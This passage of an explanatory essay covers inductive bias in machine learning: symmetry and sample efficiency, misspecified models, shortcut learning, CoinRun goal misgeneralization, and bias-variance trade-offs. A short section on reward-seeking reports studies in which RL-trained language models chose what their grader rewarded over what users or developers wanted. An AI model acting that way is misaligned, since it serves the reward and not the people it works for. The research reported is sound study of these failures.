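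Mathematicians call a set of transformations like these four rotations (counting no turn as one) a *group*. The VC dimension would fall to exactly a quarter if every orbit contained four images. It falls by less because some images, such as the all-white one, look the same after a turn and so have smaller orbits. Such images become rare as image size grows. The 65,536 images of four by four pixels form 16,456 orbits, a reduction by a factor of 3.98.

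Convolutional networks use the symmetry of shifting an image by applying the same weights at every position. This is partly why the convolutional layer described earlier needs only nine weights, while a fully connected one needs 1,048,576. Both layers can compute infinitely many functions, but the fully connected layer can compute every function the convolutional layer can, and many more.

The reduction comes partly from local connections and partly from shared weights. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) separates their effects by training two networks that process the same small patches, one with shared weights and one without. When the positions in the input are uncorrelated, the network without sharing learns in exactly the same stages but needs P times as many training steps, where P is the number of positions. Each step uses a new example,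 so it also needs P times as many examples. Correlations between positions can reduce the advantage of sharing.

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) describes a task with an even larger gap. The number of examples a fully connected network needs grows at least as fast as the square of the number of inputs, while a convolutional network can learn the task from a fixed number, however many inputs there are.

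### How much symmetry saves in theory

A smaller VC dimension improves the guarantee for the worst case, but an ordinary network might find a symmetric solution anyway. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, gave the first proof that building in a correct symmetry strictly reduces the error. Their result is for linear models with d independent Gaussian inputs and noisy outputs. If there is one output and n is greater than d + 1, the expected reduction in squared error on new data is

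$$\sigma^2 \times \frac{d - s}{n - d - 1}$$

Here σ² is the noise variance, n is the number of examples, and s is the number of independent weights left after imposing the symmetry. Suppose there are 100 inputs in a row, and reversing their order never changes the correct answer. The first weight must then equal the last, the second must equal the second to last, and so on, which leaves s = 50 independent weights. With 201 examples, the symmetry lowers the expected error by half the noise variance. With 1,101 examples, it lowers the error by only a twentieth of the noise variance, because the unconstrained model has by then nearly learned the symmetry from the data.

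In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) studied a more flexible method that predicts by comparing a new input with the stored examples. They proved that a finite group of symmetries has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by the size of the group. If quarter turns don't change the label, each example counts as four. The saving can be much larger for other groups, such as the 3,628,800 reorderings of ten interchangeable objects. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) proves a similar result, but the full factor applies only in the limit of many examples.

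Continuous symmetries can also change how fast the error falls as examples are added. In Tahmasebi and Jegelka's result, the error is proportional to n^(−s/(s + d/2)), where s now measures how smooth the target function is and d is the number of dimensions in which it varies. A function on the surface of a globe varies in two dimensions. If rotating the globe on its axis doesn't change the function, the function depends only on latitude, so d falls to 1. With s = 2, reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes 1,000 times as many examples without the symmetry and about 316 times as many with it.

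### How much symmetry saves in practice

*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested the predicted reduction in examples on a task with a known symmetry. The inputs were points in a ring, and their labels alternated around it in a pattern that repeated n times. One network averaged its output over all n rotations of the input, and another with the same number of weights did not. When n was 12, the first network reached 80% accuracy with 400 examples and the second with 6,400. This was a reduction by a factor of 16, compared with the predicted 12.

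Penalizing large weights in the ordinary network didn't reduce the number of examples needed by a comparable amount, so a general reduction in flexibility doesn't explain the result. Adding rotated copies to the training data wasn't enough either. For n of four or more, a network trained this way never reached 80% unless it also averaged over rotations when tested. With that averaging, it matched the symmetric network exactly.

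The size of the saving is less certain. In theory it should grow in proportion to n, and Adly estimated that it grew as n^1.28. But the more cautious of two analyses gave a range of −0.63 to 1.72 for the exponent, and a rerun with more closely spaced training sizes gave an estimate of −0.82, with an even wider range. In a repeat with new random seeds, the symmetric network needed 1,600 examples at n = 12 instead of the original 400. The experiment supports the claim that the right symmetry helps, but it doesn't confirm that the saving grows in proportion to n.

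How much built-in symmetry helps on images depends heavily on the amount of data. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) reports a test in which networks had to decide whether an ellipse was wider or taller. With 400 training images, a network with built-in symmetry was right 97.2% of the time, while two ordinary convolutional networks, one of them trained with rotated copies, did little better than guessing. With 2,000 or more images, all three did about equally well.

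Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, found a more gradual version of this pattern on nine collections of real images. They built quarter-turn symmetry into ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, which cut its number of weights to a sixth. When they trained both versions from scratch, the symmetric one was 10.26 percentage points more accurate on average. It identified aircraft models with 57.0% accuracy, compared with 29.1% for the original. The advantage shrank by 9.72 points for each tenfold increase in training images, which implies that it would disappear at about 267,000 images. When both networks had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the symmetric one was 2.84 points less accurate.

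The theory describes only part of this gain. Hölzl and colleagues tested another version that had to give the same answer for an image and its rotations, and it gained only about 5.3 points. The better version reused its filters in all four orientations but could still use an image's orientation when choosing a label. The gain depended little on how symmetric the images were. It was largest for aircraft, which nearly always appear the right way up, and only 1.85 points for microscope images of tissue, which have no right way up, though the tissue collection was also the largest of the nine.

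The most dramatic figure comes from NequIP, a network that predicts the forces between atoms and is built so that rotating the atoms rotates the predicted forces with them. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, reports that for water and ice, NequIP matched or exceeded an earlier model's accuracy after training on 133 arrangements of atoms instead of 133,500. The paper warns that this is a best case and that the two models differ in more than their symmetry. In a more controlled comparison of two versions of NequIP with the same number of weights, the version that kept track of directions inside the network improved faster with additional data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that this kind of advantage grows with scale.

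Building symmetry into a network doesn't reduce the number of examples it needs if it only has to handle inputs like those in its training data and a more flexible network already fits them well. In an experiment from *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), the training data covered only a narrow range of orientations. After 512 examples, the ordinary network had an error of 0.22 within that range, compared with 0.43 for the symmetric one. But the symmetric network did as well in all other orientations as it did within that range, which the ordinary network couldn't learn to do from any amount of data in the original range.

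### Measuring bias in bits

We can also measure how much bias a task requires once the learner has its training data. In the five-feature world, three examples leave the unrestricted learner with 2^29 hypotheses. Singling out the target takes 29 bits of information that the examples don't supply. If we tolerate one mistake on the 29 unseen objects, 30 of those hypotheses are acceptable, and the learner needs only about 24 bits.

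Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, turned this idea into a general measure. They define the required bias as

$$I = -\log_2 P(\text{error on new data} \le \varepsilon \mid \text{the hypothesis fits the training data})$$

where the hypothesis is a random choice from a very broad space. They calculated approximate upper bounds for several standard tasks. The bound was about 10^41 bits for ImageNet and 10^145 bits for Omniglot, in which a learner must recognize unfamiliar handwritten characters after seeing one example of each. These numbers are enormous because the requirement grows exponentially with the number of independent ways in which the inputs can vary. Boopathy and colleagues intended them to show general trends, not precise amounts.

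In *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) estimated the probability more directly. They sampled hypotheses fitted to the training data, measured their errors on new data, and fitted a curve to the distribution of those errors. They did this for two hypothesis spaces: a broad family of smooth functions, and the functions a large neural network learns from different random starting weights.

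| Task | Earlier upper bound (bits) | Smooth functions (bits) | Neural networks (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 × 10^16 | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3.4 × 10^32 | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot (new characters) | 1.8 × 10^145 | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

Using neural networks instead of smooth functions reduces the requirement by almost 99% for MNIST but by only a third for Omniglot. Boopathy and colleagues explain that an ordinary network has no built-in assumption that a new character should get the label of the example it resembles.

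Even the smallest of the three neural-network estimates, 37.6 bits, means only about one in 200 billion trained networks would reach the target accuracy. Nobody could train that many, so the estimate is only valid if the fitted curve holds far beyond the errors the researchers observed. The result also depends on the hypothesis space and the target accuracy, so no task has a single required number of bits.

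### When a smaller space makes the search harder

These bounds on the number of examples don't account for computing time. A smaller hypothesis space can make it much harder to find a hypothesis that fits.

A *3-term DNF* (disjunctive normal form) formula is a rule that joins three conjunctions with "or", such as "(red and metal) or (round and small) or heavy". With 20 features there are at most 3^60 such formulas, so about 690 examples are enough, but it is difficult to find a formula that fits them.

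A fast method for fitting 3-term DNF formulas could also decide whether a set of points, some of them joined by lines, can be colored red, green and blue so that no line joins two points of the same color. No known fast method always answers this question. To turn the question into a fitting problem, we give each point its own yes-or-no feature. For each point, we create a member that has every feature except that point's. For each line, we create a non-member that has every feature except those of the two points it joins.

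If a coloring exists, we can use it to build a formula that fits. The first conjunction requires the features of all the points that aren't red, and the other two do the same for green and blue. The member for a red point lacks only one feature, which the first conjunction doesn't require, so it satisfies that conjunction. A non-member lacks the features of two points with different colors, so it fails all three conjunctions. Conversely, given any formula that fits, we can color each point according to a conjunction that its member satisfies.

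The search becomes easy in a larger space. We can rewrite any 3-term DNF formula by choosing one demand from each conjunction in every possible way. The example above becomes "(red or round or heavy) and (red or small or heavy) and (metal or round or heavy) and (metal or small or heavy)". This is a *3-CNF* (conjunctive normal form) formula, which uses "and" to join clauses of up to three demands. Many 3-CNF formulas can't be written as 3-term DNF formulas, so the new space is much larger.

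With 20 features, there are 9,920 possible clauses. If we treat each clause as a new feature, a 3-CNF formula is just a conjunction, and the strike-out algorithm from the five-feature example can learn it. The learner starts with all 9,920 clauses and removes each one that some member violates. The price is that it needs about a hundred times as many examples:

| Hypothesis space, 20 features | Examples that suffice (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05) | Fast way to find a hypothesis that fits |
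|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 250 | Strike out demands |
| 3-term DNF | 690 | None known |
| 3-CNF | 68,800 | Strike out clauses |
| All concepts | 7.3 million | Memorize the examples |

Checking 9,920 clauses against 68,800 examples takes fewer than 700 million simple steps, which a modern computer can do in seconds. So if examples are easy to get, it may be better to search the larger space even when we assume the target is a 3-term DNF formula.

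## What happens when the assumptions are wrong

A small hypothesis space helps only if it contains the target or something close to it. Even when it contains the target, the learner may prefer a wrong rule that fits the same examples.

### A straight line for a curved truth

A learner is *misspecified* if its hypothesis space does not contain the truth. Suppose the truth is y = x², with no noise, and x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The learner considers only straight lines, h(x) = a + bx. Over this range, the averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴ are 0, 1/3, 0 and 1/5, so the average squared error of a line is

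$$E\left[(x^2 - a - bx)^2\right] = \frac15 - \frac{2a}{3} + a^2 + \frac{b^2}{3} = \left(a - \frac13\right)^2 + \frac{b^2}{3} + \frac{4}{45}$$

The best choice is a = 1/3 and b = 0, which gives the horizontal line y = 1/3 with a squared error of 4/45, or about 0.089. Anyone who trusted this line would conclude that x has no effect on y, although x determines y completely.

More data only bring the learner closer to this line. When the number of examples n is large, the expected error of the least-squares line is about 4/45 + 8/(35n), which is 0.0912 for 100 examples, 0.0891 for 1,000 and 0.0889 for 10,000. The constant 4/45 is the *approximation error*, which Sterkenburg and colleagues define as the error of the best hypothesis in the space. Giving the learner x² as an additional input would reduce this error to zero, and examples at three different values of x would then be enough to find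 the true function.

The best line also depends on which inputs the learner sees. For the same curve with inputs between 0 and 1, it was roughly y = x − 1/6. A misspecified learner can therefore reach a different conclusion when the mix of inputs changes, even if the true relationship stays the same.

### Confidence in the nearest wrong hypothesis

A Bayesian learner can become almost certain of a false hypothesis. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the learner considers only 50% and 80% and gives them equal priors. A given sequence of ten tosses with six heads has probability 0.5^10 under the first hypothesis and 0.8^6 × 0.2^4 under the second, a ratio of about 2.33. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the ratio is 2.33^10, or about 4,700, and the learner is 99.98% sure that the coin is fair.

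The posteriors have to add up to 1, so this certainty means only that 50% explains the tosses much better than 80% does. The usual measure of how far a hypothesis q is from the true distribution p is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

For this coin, the divergence is 0.020 for the 50% hypothesis and 0.105 for the 80% hypothesis. Each toss increases the logarithm of the odds in favor of the 50% hypothesis by the difference, 0.085, on average. These amounts add up, so even a small advantage per toss eventually makes the learner almost certain of the 50% hypothesis.

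*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the general result, which goes back to a 1966 paper by R. H. Berk. Under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth. More data reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally do not correct a misspecified model.

The learner's estimate of its own uncertainty can also be wrong. Suppose the straight-line learner assumes that its errors are Gaussian and equally large everywhere, when they are actually largest near x = −1 and x = 1. With plenty of data, its 95% interval for the best slope contains that slope in only about 88% of datasets.

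### When the posterior fails to settle

Sometimes the posterior does not even concentrate on the nearest hypothesis at a reasonable sample size. Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrated this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) with a learner that chooses among polynomials of degree up to 50. A coin toss determines each data point. On heads, x is random and y is Gaussian noise around 0, and on tails, both are exactly 0.

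The best prediction is y = 0 everywhere, which is also the simplest polynomial in the space. The learner's only wrong assumption is that the noise is equally large at every x. Yet with 100 points, it returned a wavy curve that predicted badly. The points at exactly (0, 0) caused this, even though they lie on the correct line, and the same learner did well without them.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, the output depended on four of the inputs, and half the data points were again exactly zero. With 50 inputs, the Bayesian learner selected needlessly complex models and overestimated the accuracy of its predictions. It recovered only with very large samples, and it needed even larger ones with 100 inputs. The additional inputs did no harm when the noise assumption was correct. They infer that the learner might never recover with unlimited inputs, but their evidence is experimental.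 Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that such a failure can occur in a more artificial classification problem.

This happens because an average of many hypotheses can describe the data better than any one of them. When averaged, wavy curves that nearly agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere give a narrow range of predictions at 0 and a wide range elsewhere, which resembles the real noise more closely than any single curve does. The wavy curves can therefore gain posterior probability by describing the noise better, even though they predict y worse.

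The proposed repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, the *learning rate*:

$$P_\eta(h \mid d) \propto P(h) \times P(d \mid h)^\eta$$

Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. In the coin example, an η of 0.4 would reduce the odds from about 4,700 to 1 to about 29 to 1.

Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with a method called SafeBayes. For each candidate value, it goes through the data in order and calculates the average loss from predicting the next point with a hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It picks the η with the lowest total loss. This penalizes a posterior whose hypotheses predict well only when their predictions are averaged. In the example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiments, it did far better than ordinary Bayes when the noise assumption was wrong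 and slightly worse when it was right.

This repair works because the space contains a good hypothesis that the ordinary posterior does not concentrate on. It would make the coin learner less confident but could not add the missing 60% hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose their data to cause the problem that the repair addresses, and they say more study is needed to find out how often real data cause it.

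### False symmetries

Building in a symmetry also restricts a learner. Suppose a learner assumes that x and −x always have the same output, which is correct for y = x². If the true function is y = x instead, the learner still has to predict the same value for 1 and −1. When x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the lowest average squared error it can reach is 1/3, by predicting 0 everywhere.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calculates the minimum error for any such symmetry. A classifier that ignores rotation gives the same label to all rotated copies of an image (its orbit), so it does best by choosing the most common label in each orbit. Its minimum error is the total probability of images whose label differs from the most common one in their orbit.

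For example, half a turn changes a printed 6 into a 9. If each digit makes up 10% of the images, a digit reader that ignores rotation gets at least 10% wrong. If 6s made up 15% and 9s 5%, the minimum would be 5%, because the reader could label both digits 6.

Wang and colleagues tested a network that ignored quarter turns and reflections against an ordinary convolutional network:

| Images | Ordinary network correct | Symmetric network correct |
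|---|---|---|
| All printed digits | 96.6% | 92.5% |
| Printed 6 | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Printed 9 | 96.1% | 76.2% |
| All handwritten digits | 98.2% | 96.2% |
| Handwritten 2 | 98.6% | 91.8% |

The symmetric network slightly exceeded the theoretical maximum of 90% on printed digits, probably because in some fonts an upside-down 9 looks different from a 6. Its errors on handwritten 2s came from reflection, which can make a 2 look like a 5.

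A learner can assume a symmetry that does not hold for every image and still give the right answers. An upside-down 4 is not a digit, so a classifier that gives an image the same label after a half turn can still label every upright 4 correctly. *Extrinsic* symmetries like this one turn real inputs into inputs that never occur. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) argues that extrinsic symmetries may help learning, but that incorrect symmetries always harm it.

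Wang and colleagues found that an extrinsic symmetry can also harm performance. In one test, a simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of its workspace were different shades of grey. One network had to flip its actions whenever the scene flipped, so it could tell left from right only by learning the shades. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network. The correct behaviour was in the symmetric network's hypothesis space, but the symmetry made it harder to learn.

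### Shortcut rules

A learner can also miss the true rule because the training examples do not distinguish it from another rule. In the five-feature world, suppose every member in the training data begins with 11 and every non-member begins with 00. The three conjunctions that fit are 1????, ?1??? and 11???. All three would still fit if the learner saw all sixteen objects that begin with 11 or 00. The learner's preference among them determines how it labels an object that begins with 10 or 01. A *shortcut* is a rule that works only because of a coincidence in the training data, such as the first two features always matching.

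Photographs contain many coincidences like this. A cat usually has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a network could learn to recognize cats by either one. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two by making 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed each image to people for 0.3 seconds and asked them to choose one of 16 categories.

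Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. The figure for ResNet-50, a widely used network, was 22.1%.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made the original textures useless for telling objects apart. After training on these images, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time, so its architecture already allowed it to use shape.

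Ordinary photographs did little to make it do so. Another network, which could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, included the correct label in its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10.0% of the repainted ones.

### The dispute over texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in the mixed images included colour and small pieces of outline. It also filled the background, so the images contained more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose shape.

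The cue a network follows when two conflict does not show how much it normally relies on each. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They smoothed surfaces to reduce texture and converted the images to grey to remove colour. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names.

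| Information removed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

The figures are percentages of the accuracy on the original images. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

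The comparison between local shape and texture is less clear than it appears in the table, because the two methods did not remove equal amounts of information. By the researchers' measures, smoothing with nearly the same settings left 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Removing texture also lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, but lowered people's by only 2%.

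I think the 2025 experiment gives good reason to doubt that texture alone explains the original result. But both experiments suggest that the older networks relied on small local patterns much more than people do, and that different training can change this even when the architecture stays the same.

### The coin at the end of the level

A shortcut can affect actions as well as labels. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries out actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward came from reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level.

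The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. During training, getting the coin and running right had always earned the same reward.

An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, measured how often this happens. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that chose randomly among moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

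A few examples that separate the two rules can greatly reduce the failure. Langosco and colleagues found this when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

Sometimes it is unclear which rule is right. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The reward had not specified whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

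### Which behaviours training favours

Langosco and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to produce a substitute goal if that goal depends on simpler features or brings more frequent success than the intended one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tries to measure such pressures. It uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to track traits in language models that the reward does not explicitly target.

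In the simplest form of the equation, selection changes the average level of a trait by the covariance between the trait and relative success. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task have some trait. Training gives those attempts a weight of 1.2 and the others 0.8, because attempts with the trait happen to get more reward. The trait's share rises from 50% to 60%, even if the reward does not measure the trait. Running right could spread among CoinRun attempts in the same way, because the attempts that went right were the ones that reached the coin.

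Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and reinforcement learning methods. One aim is to find out which pressures spread unwanted traits, so that developers can change the training itself.

More varied training removed the shortcut in CoinRun, but it could favour a different one. *Physics of RL* considers *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what will earn reward and does that. Reward-seeking can work in every environment, while a rule such as "run right" works in only some. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very improbable.

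The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to choose the behavior the grader rewarded. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this effect with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it.

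### Detecting the failures

A *learning curve* shows how the error on new data changes as the number of training examples grows. If the curve flattens well above zero, the learner may be misspecified, but noise can have the same effect. Suppose we add noise with a variance of 0.05 to y = x². The error of a straight-line learner levels off near 0.139, and that of a learner that considers quadratic curves near 0.05. If a more flexible learner does better on new data, the first learner's restriction probably causes some of its error. Measuring y repeatedly at the same x shows how much of the error is noise.

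*Residuals*, the differences between the observed and predicted values, can show what a model is missing. For the line y = 1/3, with no noise, they average −1/4 when x is between −1/2 and 1/2 and +1/4 when it is outside that range. Their overall average and their correlation with x are both zero, so we see the pattern only if we plot them or compare ranges of x. For a classifier, we can count which labels it confuses. Many errors between 6 and 9, and few elsewhere, would suggest that an assumption of rotational symmetry is false.

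The spread of the residuals can also reveal a wrong assumption. In Grünwald and van Ommen's polynomial example, the learner assumes that the noise is the same everywhere, but the data have none at x = 0 and considerable noise elsewhere. They also divide a learner's actual squared error by the error its model predicts, and a ratio above 1 shows that the learner is overconfident. Jewson describes another check, *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats the analysis with slightly different assumptions. If the conclusions change a lot, the original assumptions should be re-examined.

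These checks can all miss a shortcut. The CoinRun agent would pass any test on new levels with the coin at the right-hand end, however many levels we used. To detect a shortcut, we need inputs for which the competing rules give different answers. In the five-feature example, an object beginning with 10 distinguishes 1???? from the other two conjunctions. Moving the coin away from the right-hand end shows whether the agent is seeking the coin or running right.

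Someone has to think of the competing rule before designing such a test, and the result needs a suitable comparison. A success rate of 59% is little evidence that the agent was seeking the coin, because running right achieves almost as much. The test can also leave other explanations open. The coin in CoinRun was always next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall instead of running right. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to separate these two rules, and the results favoured running right.

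## The trade-off between strong assumptions and flexibility

A test that separates two rules, such as moving the coin in CoinRun, can show that a learner's assumptions are wrong. One remedy is to weaken the assumptions so that the learner can consider more hypotheses, but this also gives it more ways to fit accidents in its training data. Weaker assumptions therefore reduce the error from wrong assumptions and increase the error from overfitting. Which effect is larger depends mostly on the amount of data.

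### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose the truth is a function f, and each observed output y equals f(x) plus random noise with mean 0 and variance σ². A learner trained on the dataset D returns the function h_D. Another dataset of the same size would have given a different function, so let h̄(x) be the learner's average prediction at x over all such datasets. The error on a new observation at x splits into three parts:

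$$y - h_D(x) = [\,y - f(x)\,] + [\,f(x) - \bar h(x)\,] + [\,\bar h(x) - h_D(x)\,]$$

The next step is to square both sides and average over datasets and over the noise in y. The products of different brackets all average to zero. The first bracket is fresh noise, which has mean 0 and doesn't depend on the training data. The second is the same for every dataset, and the third averages to zero by the definition of h̄. Only the squares remain:

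$$E\left[(y - h_D(x))^2\right] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f(x) - \bar h(x))^2}_{\text{statistical bias squared}} + \underbrace{E\left[(h_D(x) - \bar h(x))^2\right]}_{\text{variance}}$$

For example, suppose the true value at some x is 10, and four equally likely datasets lead the learner to predict 6, 8, 8 and 10. The average prediction is 8, so the statistical bias is 2 and its square is 4. The variance is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. The squared errors are 16, 4, 4 and 0, which average 6, the sum of the squared bias and the variance. Noise with a variance of 1 would raise the expected squared error on a new observation to 7.

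### Three polynomial learners

Griffiths used a simulation to show how the hypothesis space affects bias and variance. The data came from a quadratic curve with Gaussian noise. Three learners each chose the function with the smallest sum of squared errors, the first from straight lines, the second from quadratic curves and the third from eighth-degree polynomials. Each space contains the one before it, so a learner with a larger space always fits the same training points at least as well as a learner with a smaller one.

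Griffiths generated 100 datasets of ten points and plotted the 100 functions that each learner produced, along with their average. The straight lines varied moderately from dataset to dataset, and their average was far from the true curve. The quadratic curves varied little, and their average was close to the true curve. The average of the eighth-degree polynomials was also close, but the individual polynomials differed greatly. Any one of them was likely to predict badly, although it passed very near its ten training points.

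Griffiths then repeated the simulation with 100 points in each dataset. The straight lines were still wrong on average, but the quadratic and eighth-degree learners now had almost the same variance, so the extra flexibility did little harm.

The variance of a least-squares fit grows in proportion to its number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a learner has p parameters and n training points, and the noise in the outputs has variance σ². The noise varies in n independent directions, and the fitted function can follow it in only p of them, so the variance of the fit, averaged over the training inputs, is pσ²/n. This gives 2σ²/n for a line, 3σ²/n for a quadratic and 9σ²/n for an eighth-degree polynomial.

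The table applies this formula to y = x², with inputs spaced evenly between −1 and 1 and a noise variance of 1. Each figure is the squared bias plus the variance, averaged over the training inputs. The eighth-degree polynomial's error can be much larger between those inputs.

| Training points | Line | Quadratic | Eighth degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 0.188 | 0.150 | 0.450 |
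| 100 | 0.109 | 0.030 | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

With ten points, the line does slightly better than the quadratic. The true function is not a line, but assuming one reduces variance more than it increases bias. With 20 points the quadratic is best, and with 100 even the eighth-degree learner does better than the line. The best strength of bias therefore depends on how much data the learner has and how noisy the data are. If the noise variance is 0.1, the quadratic does better than the line with only ten points, with an error of 0.03 against about 0.10, as it did in Griffiths's simulation.

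A preference bias involves the same trade-off. In the earlier ridge regression example with one weight, suppose the true weight is 4, the penalty strength is 1 and there is one observation. The penalty halves the estimate, so its average is 2 and its squared bias is 4. It also cuts the variance from σ² to σ²/4. The penalty therefore reduces the expected error if σ² is greater than 16/3 and increases it if σ² is less.

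### Approximation and estimation error

Learning theory has a second way to split the error. Let R(h) be the average error of a hypothesis h on new data, h* the best hypothesis in the space, and ĥ the one that fits the training data best. Then

$$R(\hat h) - R(f) = \underbrace{R(\hat h) - R(h^*)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R(h^*) - R(f)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

The straight line fitted to y = x² illustrates the approximation error. The *estimation error* comes from choosing a hypothesis worse than the best one available. Subtracting R(f) removes the noise, which Sterkenburg and colleagues count as part of the approximation error.

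A larger hypothesis space tends to lower the approximation error and raise the estimation error, much as it lowers bias and raises variance. The two splits are not equivalent in general, as Brown and Ali (2024) show in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, but many writers treat them as the same. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), for instance, say in *Statistical Learning Theory* that statisticians call the estimation error the variance and the approximation error the bias.

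Estimation error describes one hypothesis trained on one dataset, while bias and variance are averages over many datasets. Approximation error depends on the best hypothesis in the space, whereas statistical bias depends on the learner's average prediction, which may be a function the learner could never return.

Brown and Ali illustrate this with regression stumps. A stump cuts the inputs in one place and predicts one constant value on each side. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the true outputs are 0, 1 and 2. Two stumps fit equally well:

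| Input | Truth | Cut after 1 | Cut after 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 |

Each stump has an average squared error of 1/6, and no other stump does better, so the approximation error is 1/6. If the training data contain all three inputs and a tiny amount of noise, the learner returns something very close to one of the two stumps, each about half the time. Its estimation error is almost zero, because the two stumps tie for best in the space. But the squared bias is only 1/24, because the average of the two stumps is closer to the truth than either stump is. The remaining 1/8, three quarters of the error, is variance.

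The general relationship, according to Brown and Ali, is

$$\text{bias}^2 = \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation bias}$$
$$\text{variance} = \text{optimisation error} + \text{estimation variance}$$

The *estimation bias* is the error of the average prediction minus the error of the best hypothesis in the space. For the stumps it is 1/24 − 1/6 = −1/8. The *estimation variance* is the average error of the trained hypotheses minus the error of their average prediction. Here it is 1/8. The *optimisation error* is the extra error when training doesn't find the best-fitting hypothesis. It is zero in this example but often matters for neural networks.

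Low statistical bias doesn't prove that the hypothesis space contains a good hypothesis, because a negative estimation bias can hide the space's limits. Brown and Ali trained regression trees of increasing depth on synthetic data, and the statistical bias fell to zero after depth six. The approximation error was still above zero, so even the best tree of that depth couldn't match the truth. They found a similar pattern with nearest-neighbour prediction.

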